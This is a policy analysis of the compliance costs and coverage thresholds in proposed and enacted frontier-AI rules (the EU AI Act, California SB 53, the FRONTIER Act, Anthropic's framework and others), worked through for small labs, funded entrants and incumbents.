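A strict licence would cost the incumbent 38 per cent as much as its final training run, or 0.6 per cent of its yearly spending. Opponents of licensing could accurately cite the first figure and supporters the second, but the second is more informative because most of the cost is lost sales and extra computing for customers, which have little to do with the cost of training. The incumbent would need approval for each new model, but even five sets of tests and paperwork at the high values would cost less than $40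 million, about 0.1 per cent of its yearly spending.

The fairest way to measure the small lab's licensing cost is as a share of its yearly spending, since the lab pays for approval out of the same budget as its research. This measure also gives the lowest percentage. A light licence takes 4 per cent of the budget, which is a nuisance, and a strict one takes a quarter. Some small labs spend much less on research. If a lab distilled a stronger model and spent only $15 million a year in total, a light licence would take 13 per cent of its budget, and a strict one would take 57 per cent before counting any delay.

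The funded entrant's result depends almost entirely on which version of the licence applies. The light version costs between 0.4 and 4 per cent on every comparison, which agrees with Belfield's "small fraction". The strict version costs more than the final training run.

Under a strict licence, the small lab's costs would fall from $12.5 million in the first year to about $8.9 million in the second, because it would already have its filter, its quality management system and most of its security. Evaluations would cost the same unless the lab could reuse the human results.

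### Which input matters most

Starting from the strict licence and relaxing one condition at a time shows where the money goes:

| Change to the strict licence | Small lab | Funded entrant |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $12.5 million | $113 million |
| Only 2 per cent of spending is attributable to the wait | $10.3 million | $69 million |
| Review takes 14 days | $10.4 million | $71 million |
| Level 2 certificate and one engineer replace Level 3 security | $9.7 million | $88 million |
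| No customers leave for good | $11.0 million | $95 million |
| Filter adds 1 per cent to running costs | $11.4 million | $99 million |
| Evaluators reuse published human results | $11.6 million | $112 million |

The entrant's biggest saving would come from lowering the share of its spending attributable to the wait, but nobody has measured that share. Shortening the review would save almost as much, and a legislature can control its length directly. Reusing published human results would save less than 1 per cent of the entrant's bill. The entrant would gain more from a law that guaranteed a decision within two weeks than from one that paid for all of its evaluations.

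The small lab's total depends most on the cost of security. The table uses the Defense Department's price for a small firm. If an authority decided that a lab with thousands of chips needed the same protection as a larger firm, security would cost $25.4 million instead of $3.3 million. The total would rise to $34.6 million, nearly six times the cost of the final run and more than two-thirds of the lab's yearly spending. A lab that rents its chips might avoid most of this cost if the authority accepted the cloud company's certificate.

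The table leaves out application fees, the rent on chips that sit idle before training, and the business a lab would lose if it could no longer publish its weights. An application fee as high as the Food and Drug Administration's $4.6 million would more than triple the small lab's bill under a light licence.

### One start-up's experience

A cost that is a small share of a company's spending can still wipe out its profit. Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, simulated this with a start-up that has $2 million in revenue and keeps 40 per cent of it after the direct costs of its product. The start-up spends 12 per cent of revenue on other expenses, 5 per cent on compliance costs that grow with sales, and a fixed $200,000 on compliance. Its profit is $260,000, a margin of 13 per cent. If the fixed compliance cost triples to $600,000, it loses $140,000,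 a margin of minus 7 per cent. For a company with ten times the revenue, the same increase, from $200,000 to $600,000, cuts the margin only from 22 to 20 per cent.

Wu and Liu chose these inputs for illustration, and the simulation does not concern frontier models. Their larger company, which they call a tech giant, has revenue of only $20 million. The gap between the two companies results from giving both the same fixed cost, so the simulation illustrates the effect of a fixed cost but is not evidence that AI rules impose one. A profitable small company may also have little room for higher costs. In the simulation, an increase in the start-up's fixed compliance cost from $200,000 to $460,000 would eliminate its profit.

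Wu and Liu, who run the autonomous-driving start-up PerceptIn, describe what it spent on compliance. For a pilot project in a European city, the company planned to spend 20 days of staff time and $10,000 on satisfying regulators. It spent 400 days and $200,000, because each answer from its engineers led to another round of questions. In China, which had no detailed testing standards, it paid $25,000 a month for a test site it had not budgeted for. On average, compliance cost $344,000 per project, 2.3 times as much as research and development.

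These figures come from one company's executives, and a vehicle on a public road raises different issues from a language model. But AI evaluators also lack settled tests, and a small lab could face the same repeated questions. If its paperwork under a light licence overran as badly as PerceptIn's did in Europe, the cost would rise from $0.4 million to nearly $8 million, more than the lab spent on its final training run.

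## Which small and new developers the rules would cover

The small lab in the worked budgets would avoid the heavy duties in almost every rule that has a numerical threshold, because training its model takes too little computation. The incumbent would face all of those duties. The funded entrant's duties would depend on whether lawmakers measure computation, revenue or spending, and on how they combine the measures.

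None of the American or European laws in the table requires approval before release. Of the main proposals, only Representative Jayapal's charter plan and the bill by Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler clearly would.

| Law or proposal | Status | Whom it covers | Main duties | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the weights | No |
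| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Release and incident reports; above the revenue line, a public safety framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Much as in California | Safety framework, release and incident reports | No |
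| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | House bill | Above 10^26 FLOP | Release and incident reports | No, but officials could suspend a model |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | House bill | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Also a safety framework, yearly audit and registration | As above |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | House bill | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Also a licensed verifier | As above |
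| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Above 10^25 FLOP, and either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Tests, risk reports, outside evaluator, security | No, but an agency could stop further releases |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Probably as in the framework | Tests, reports, outside evaluators | No, but a judge could halt a model |
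| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | House bill | Models that the Commerce Department would define | Give the National Security Agency access and information | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |
| Jayapal's charter | Outline | Every "AI company" | Charter, government testing, new board seats | Yes, for high-risk systems |

### Duties below the revenue line

Even a company without revenue has duties under California's law if it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It must publish a short report when it releases the model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and respect the rights of whistleblowers. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and the law's civil penalties apply only to them.

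New York and Illinois follow a similar pattern. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws with a June 2026 federal draft, which closely tracked them but added a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers. Under the draft, a new company with a huge model and no revenue would have been exempt from the federal rules but would still have had to file basic reports with the states.

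The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, has no revenue test in its lowest tier. Under the U.S. House text, every developer above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and to the police within 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger. Complying would cost little, but each day of a violation would count separately and could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A start-up that filed a report 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million.

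The bill's emergency power would also apply to the lowest tier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model with a provisional order for up to 45 days, followed by a final order for 90 days, renewable only after a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. A 45-day suspension would cost the funded entrant about $25 million if a fifth of its spending were attributable to the wait.

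The procedure would still improve on what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June. No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a new developer would know who could stop its product, on what grounds and for how long.

Large developers would also have to register. They could not develop, release or run a frontier model unless they had a current disclosure statement and had paid a fee. This resembles a licence, though the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. A private company would have to name everyone who owned 5 per cent or more of it at any time in the past five years. A start-up that has raised money several times may find this awkward but not expensive.

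### Proposals that would require approval

The Gottheimer and Lawler bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a model, and up to 30 more if needed, according to MeriTalk. A 60-day wait would cost the funded entrant about $33 million on the same assumption. The agency would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would review substantial modifications as well as new models, so a developer that made four such changes a year could have updates under review for 120 days of the year, at 30 days each, though it could keep selling the older version.

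The Commerce Department would write the rules for covered models. MeriTalk reports no computation or revenue threshold, so a small lab can't yet tell whether the bill would cover it. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would suit the bill's purpose better than one based on money, but it could cover a small lab with a strong coding model.

Jayapal's outline is the only proposal that would clearly cover small labs. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their charters, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority for theirs, according to Broadband Breakfast. High-risk systems would also have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. Every charter would need renewal after ten years.

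The duties would fall hardest on the smallest companies. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Each company would need an independent chief safety officer and board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An incumbent with thousands of employees could fill these posts internally or easily afford to hire for them. At a lab with 20 staff, the safety officer alone would increase headcount by 5 per cent.

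The funded entrant spends $1 billion a year, so investors almost certainly value it above $1 billion. It would therefore need the approval of Congress, which has no deadline for passing anything. It would also have to choose between owning AI systems and owning the infrastructure that runs them, whereas a small lab that rents its chips already doesn't own both. However, the outline does not define an "AI company", and Jayapal has not yet turned it into a bill.

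Two other drafts would let the government block models without requiring approval for each one. The Senate draft would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan. Anthropic's draft bill sets a narrower test. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model.

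Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would be more predictable than the Act for a new developer, because a judge would hear the case before the model came off the market. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) bases its description of who would be covered on the company's June framework, so the draft's thresholds may differ.

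### Where the three developers fall

Whether a model crosses a computation threshold depends on how much computation its developer can buy. By Salvador's figures, a 10^26 FLOP training run cost just over $150 million in 2024. If the price halves every two years, the same run costs about $75 million in late 2026. At that price, the small lab can buy about 8 × 10^24 FLOP with its $6 million, the entrant about 1.3 × 10^26 with its $100 million, and the incumbent about 7 × 10^26 with its $500 million.

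| | Small lab | Funded entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lighter duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| State laws | None | Basic reports | All duties |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Lowest tier, then large | Very large |
| Anthropic's framework | None | None until its research spending exceeds $1 billion | All duties |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | Depends on the regulations | Probably a review | Review |
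| Jayapal's charter | Charter from the new authority, if worth under $1 billion | Charter from Congress | Charter from Congress |

The small lab is close to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If chips keep improving at the same rate, $6 million will buy that much compute by the middle of 2027, and the lab's next model could carry the same legal presumption of systemic risk as an incumbent's. If a run of that size instead costs tens of millions of euros, as the Commission estimated in 2024, the lab would reach the threshold a few years later. The Commission can raise the threshold, and a developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Act can't be counted on to leave cheap models in the lighter tier.

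The entrant would pass the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test after about a year, but the large tier also requires revenue, so the entrant would stay in the lowest tier until it had sold more than $50 million. With sales of $10 million a month, that would happen in the sixth month after release. Under the bill, the figures are checked on the first day of each month, and a company then has 90 days to comply, so the entrant could sell its first model for about nine months before it needed a safety framework or an auditor. A company that spent $5 billion a year and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier indefinitely.

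Anthropic's framework would apply its full set of duties to a developer that has a model above 10^25 FLOP and meets either of two financial tests, rather than both. One test is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so a developer could be covered even if it had no customers. The entrant in the example spends $1 billion on everything, which leaves it just under that threshold, but a slightly better-funded one would be covered. The framework would therefore demand more than the FRONTIER Act from a very well-funded newcomer, and less from a company that spends $400 million a year and has $100 million in sales.

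At the rates they disclosed, MiniMax and Z.ai would spend roughly $420 million and $650 million on research computing over 36 months, well below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold.

The federal bill would be stricter than California's law for some new companies. With $120 million in yearly sales, the entrant is far below California's $500 million threshold, but the federal bill would still require it to provide a safety framework and a yearly audit. As introduced, the bill would also override the three state laws on frontier safety, so the entrant would report to one government instead of several. But Representative Trahan, one of the sponsors, is reworking the bill so that it overrides only less stringent state laws, and may advance it without her Republican co-author, according to Politico reporting cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.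 A new developer might then have to follow both the federal law and any stricter state laws.

### Revenue, spending or computation

Much of the dispute over thresholds comes from using one number to measure both how dangerous a model might be and whether its developer can pay for compliance. Computation is a rough measure of the first, and revenue of the second.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at the governor's request, sorts thresholds into four kinds. They can be based on the developer, such as its number of employees; on cost, including training computation; on the model, such as its results in safety tests; or on the model's impact, such as how many people use it. The academics thought general measures of company size were a poor choice for AI because a company with few employees can build a very capable model. They considered computation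 the most useful cost measure for now, but preferred to combine it with other measures. SB 53 does so, using computation to determine which models it covers and revenue to determine how much their developers must do.

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in many young AI companies that a computation threshold might cover, would rather set the threshold by revenue. Writing for the firm, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that lawmakers should wait until a company has proved itself in the market before applying the rules to it, because only then can it afford lawyers and auditors.

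Thresholds based on the cost of training a model are hard to apply when one company builds on another's work. If one company spends $40 million on the first stage of training and another spends $10 million improving the result, it isn't clear whether the second company has a $10 million model or a $50 million one. For a small DeepSeek model built on Meta's Llama, one estimate puts the final training run at under $1,000 and all the research behind the model, at both companies, at close to $1 billion. A regulator could defend almost any figure between those two as the model's cost.

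The FRONTIER Act's spending test avoids most of this problem. It counts what a company and its affiliates paid for all their AI development over 36 months, whichever model the money went into, so a company can work out the total from its own accounts. The bill's definition of a frontier model still has the problem. Its 10^26 FLOP threshold includes the original training run and any later training that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", and SB 53 has nearly the same wording. Neither text makes clear whether a small lab that adapts another company's open-weight model must count the computation that company used to train it. If it must, a lab could become a frontier developer by spending a few thousand dollars. A sentence excluding other companies' training would remove the doubt.

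Appenzeller and Perault also object that computation thresholds go out of date. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). Two years later, anyone could download models with up to 670 billion. The thresholds in current bills are ageing too, though more slowly. U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) used 10^26 operations, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same number two years later, when a training run of that size costs about half as much. This is a good reason to keep revising a threshold, but not to replace it with revenue, which doesn't measure what a model can do.

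The level of a revenue threshold matters as much as the choice to use revenue. Appenzeller and Perault concede that a low threshold would cover start-ups that need all their money to build a product, citing a Colorado proposal of $5 million. The small lab, with $10 million in sales, would be above it. They also mention a Texas proposal of $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so that threshold would exempt it even though the government thought its model dangerous enough to take off the market.

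The FRONTIER Act would require release and incident reports from any start-up that trained a large enough model. Its audits and verifiers would apply only to the few companies developing the most powerful models. Supporters say the bill's thresholds already spare small companies, and Representative Scott Franklin, quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office, says the whole bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", not start-ups.

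The companies with heavier duties could probably afford them. A developer that only just qualified as large would spend about $333 million a year on AI. The funded entrant's budget for evaluation, audit and paperwork, $1.5 million to $5.3 million, would be 0.5 to 1.6 per cent of that. Adding the Defense Department's figure of $25.4 million for strong security at a larger firm would bring the top of the range to about 9 per cent in the first year, a noticeable but survivable expense. These figures don't include the cost of waiting for approval, because the bill doesn't require approval.

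### How many models will cross each line

A fixed computation threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90 per cent ranges).

These are counts of models, and an incumbent may release several a year, so the number of companies would be much smaller. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected at most 15 companies above 10^26 FLOP when it proposed its reporting rule in 2024. A legislature would most need a forecast of how many small or new companies will cross either threshold, but nobody seems to have published one.

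Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady and permanently exempt small labs. But it would also exempt a model once another developer had trained a large enough one, even though the exempted model would be just as dangerous as before.

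If 50 models a year crossed a fixed threshold and each needed a 30-day review, the licensing authority would have about four reviews under way at any time. With 15 models a year, it would usually have one. Small developers covered by a fixed threshold would therefore join a longer queue.

### The objection that cheap models can be dangerous too

Exempting small labs saves them money but assumes that cheap models are safe. If the trend Salvador cites continues, the computation needed for a given level of performance will halve every eight months, so abilities that take 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 by early 2029. Chips would also be cheaper by then, so the training run would cost between $3 million and $4 million. A small lab could afford that, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor the state laws would apply to it.

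In its present form, the FRONTIER Act gives officials no way to extend the rules to models below its thresholds. They would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms and cheaper chips, but could only raise them. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The emergency power would not help, because it applies only to frontier models.

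Anthropic accepts the point about falling computation and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. The European Commission can already place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk tier based on its abilities or number of users. Capability thresholds add a cost, because a developer has to test its model to find out whether the rule applies, but that cost can be small. At the prices Hugging Face reported, running nine benchmarks eight times costs about $36,000, or 0.6 per cent of the cost of the small lab's training run, and a lab whose model did badly on the right tests could stop there.

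Another reply is that the largest developers usually reach a dangerous ability first. If the rules apply to them, the government learns what the ability looks like, and hospitals, software makers and vaccine producers get some time to prepare before cheaper models catch up. The second half of Anthropic's framework proposes spending on defences that would work against an attack "wherever the capability originates". The argument is reasonable if the defenders use the time. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a small lab with a tenth of the computation is a little over two years behind, but Anthropic says that surveillance systems, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take years to build.

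A cheap copy of a model can add danger even when an equally capable model is already on sale, if the existing model sits behind filters and anyone can download the copy. An exemption for small developers is therefore easiest to defend for hosted models and weak models, and hardest to defend for a capable model that the lab plans to release for download.

### Cutting the burden without exempting anyone

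Governments could keep small labs inside the rules but reduce their costs, most simply by charging them lower fees. The EU AI Act requires lower fees for small firms when outside bodies assess high-risk AI products. The FRONTIER Act would require only that officials collect enough from large developers to pay for the register, without specifying how to divide the cost among them.

The division matters more if an authority has to recover the cost of testing. Suppose it needs $100 million a year, the budget Representative Obernolte has suggested for the government's testing centre, and collects it from ten developers that together spend $100 billion. If they split it equally, each pays $10 million, a fifth of the small lab's yearly budget. If they pay in proportion to spending, the small lab owes $50,000, the funded entrant $1 million and an incumbent with Anthropic's budget $34 million. Incumbents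 would then be paying for their competitors' reviews, and might reasonably ask for some say in how the authority spends the money.

Fees are a small part of the cost, though, and a small lab would save more if public money paid for the tests. Anthropic suggests that the government or a common industry fund pay evaluators, and proposes that officials rate evaluators and sometimes assign the best ones to developers at random. Its aim is to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Evaluators are scarce, so assignment would also help a small lab that none of them wanted as a client. Paying for evaluation and audit at 20 small labs would cost $46 million a year, at the high estimate of $2.3 million each. Under a strict licence, each lab would still face about $10 million in costs, mostly from security and delay.

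Free reviews might attract developers that want an official stamp for publicity, a risk that the co-founder of the reactor company Oklo raised about low nuclear fees. An authority could pay for a full review only after a cheap screening test suggested that a model was capable enough to need one.

Reusing earlier evaluations saves money mainly for companies that have already done some. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would publish a new system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) only if the model was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had weaker safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report for a "substantial modification", which officials would have 180 days to define. Both rules would let an incumbent make small updates without a new report, but neither would help a newcomer with its first model. To help newcomers, a rule would have to let a lab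 that builds on another company's open-weight model rely on that company's tests and evaluate only what its own training had changed. That would be safe for minor changes, but less safe when the lab has removed or weakened the original safeguards.

Fixed deadlines would help the funded entrant most, as the worked budgets showed. The deadline in the Gottheimer and Lawler bill is less useful for planning because the bill allows for a possible second month. An understaffed agency could also run out of time and let a dangerous model through. It could reduce that risk by deciding in the first few days which models need a full review and letting the others be released at once.

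A newcomer would also benefit from time to prepare after it first crosses a threshold. The FRONTIER Act allows 90 days. The funded entrant's light budget assumes two engineers working for six months to build a filter and its supporting systems. Under a licensing law with the same 90-day period, the entrant would have to either hire twice as many people or start before it knew whether the rule applied.
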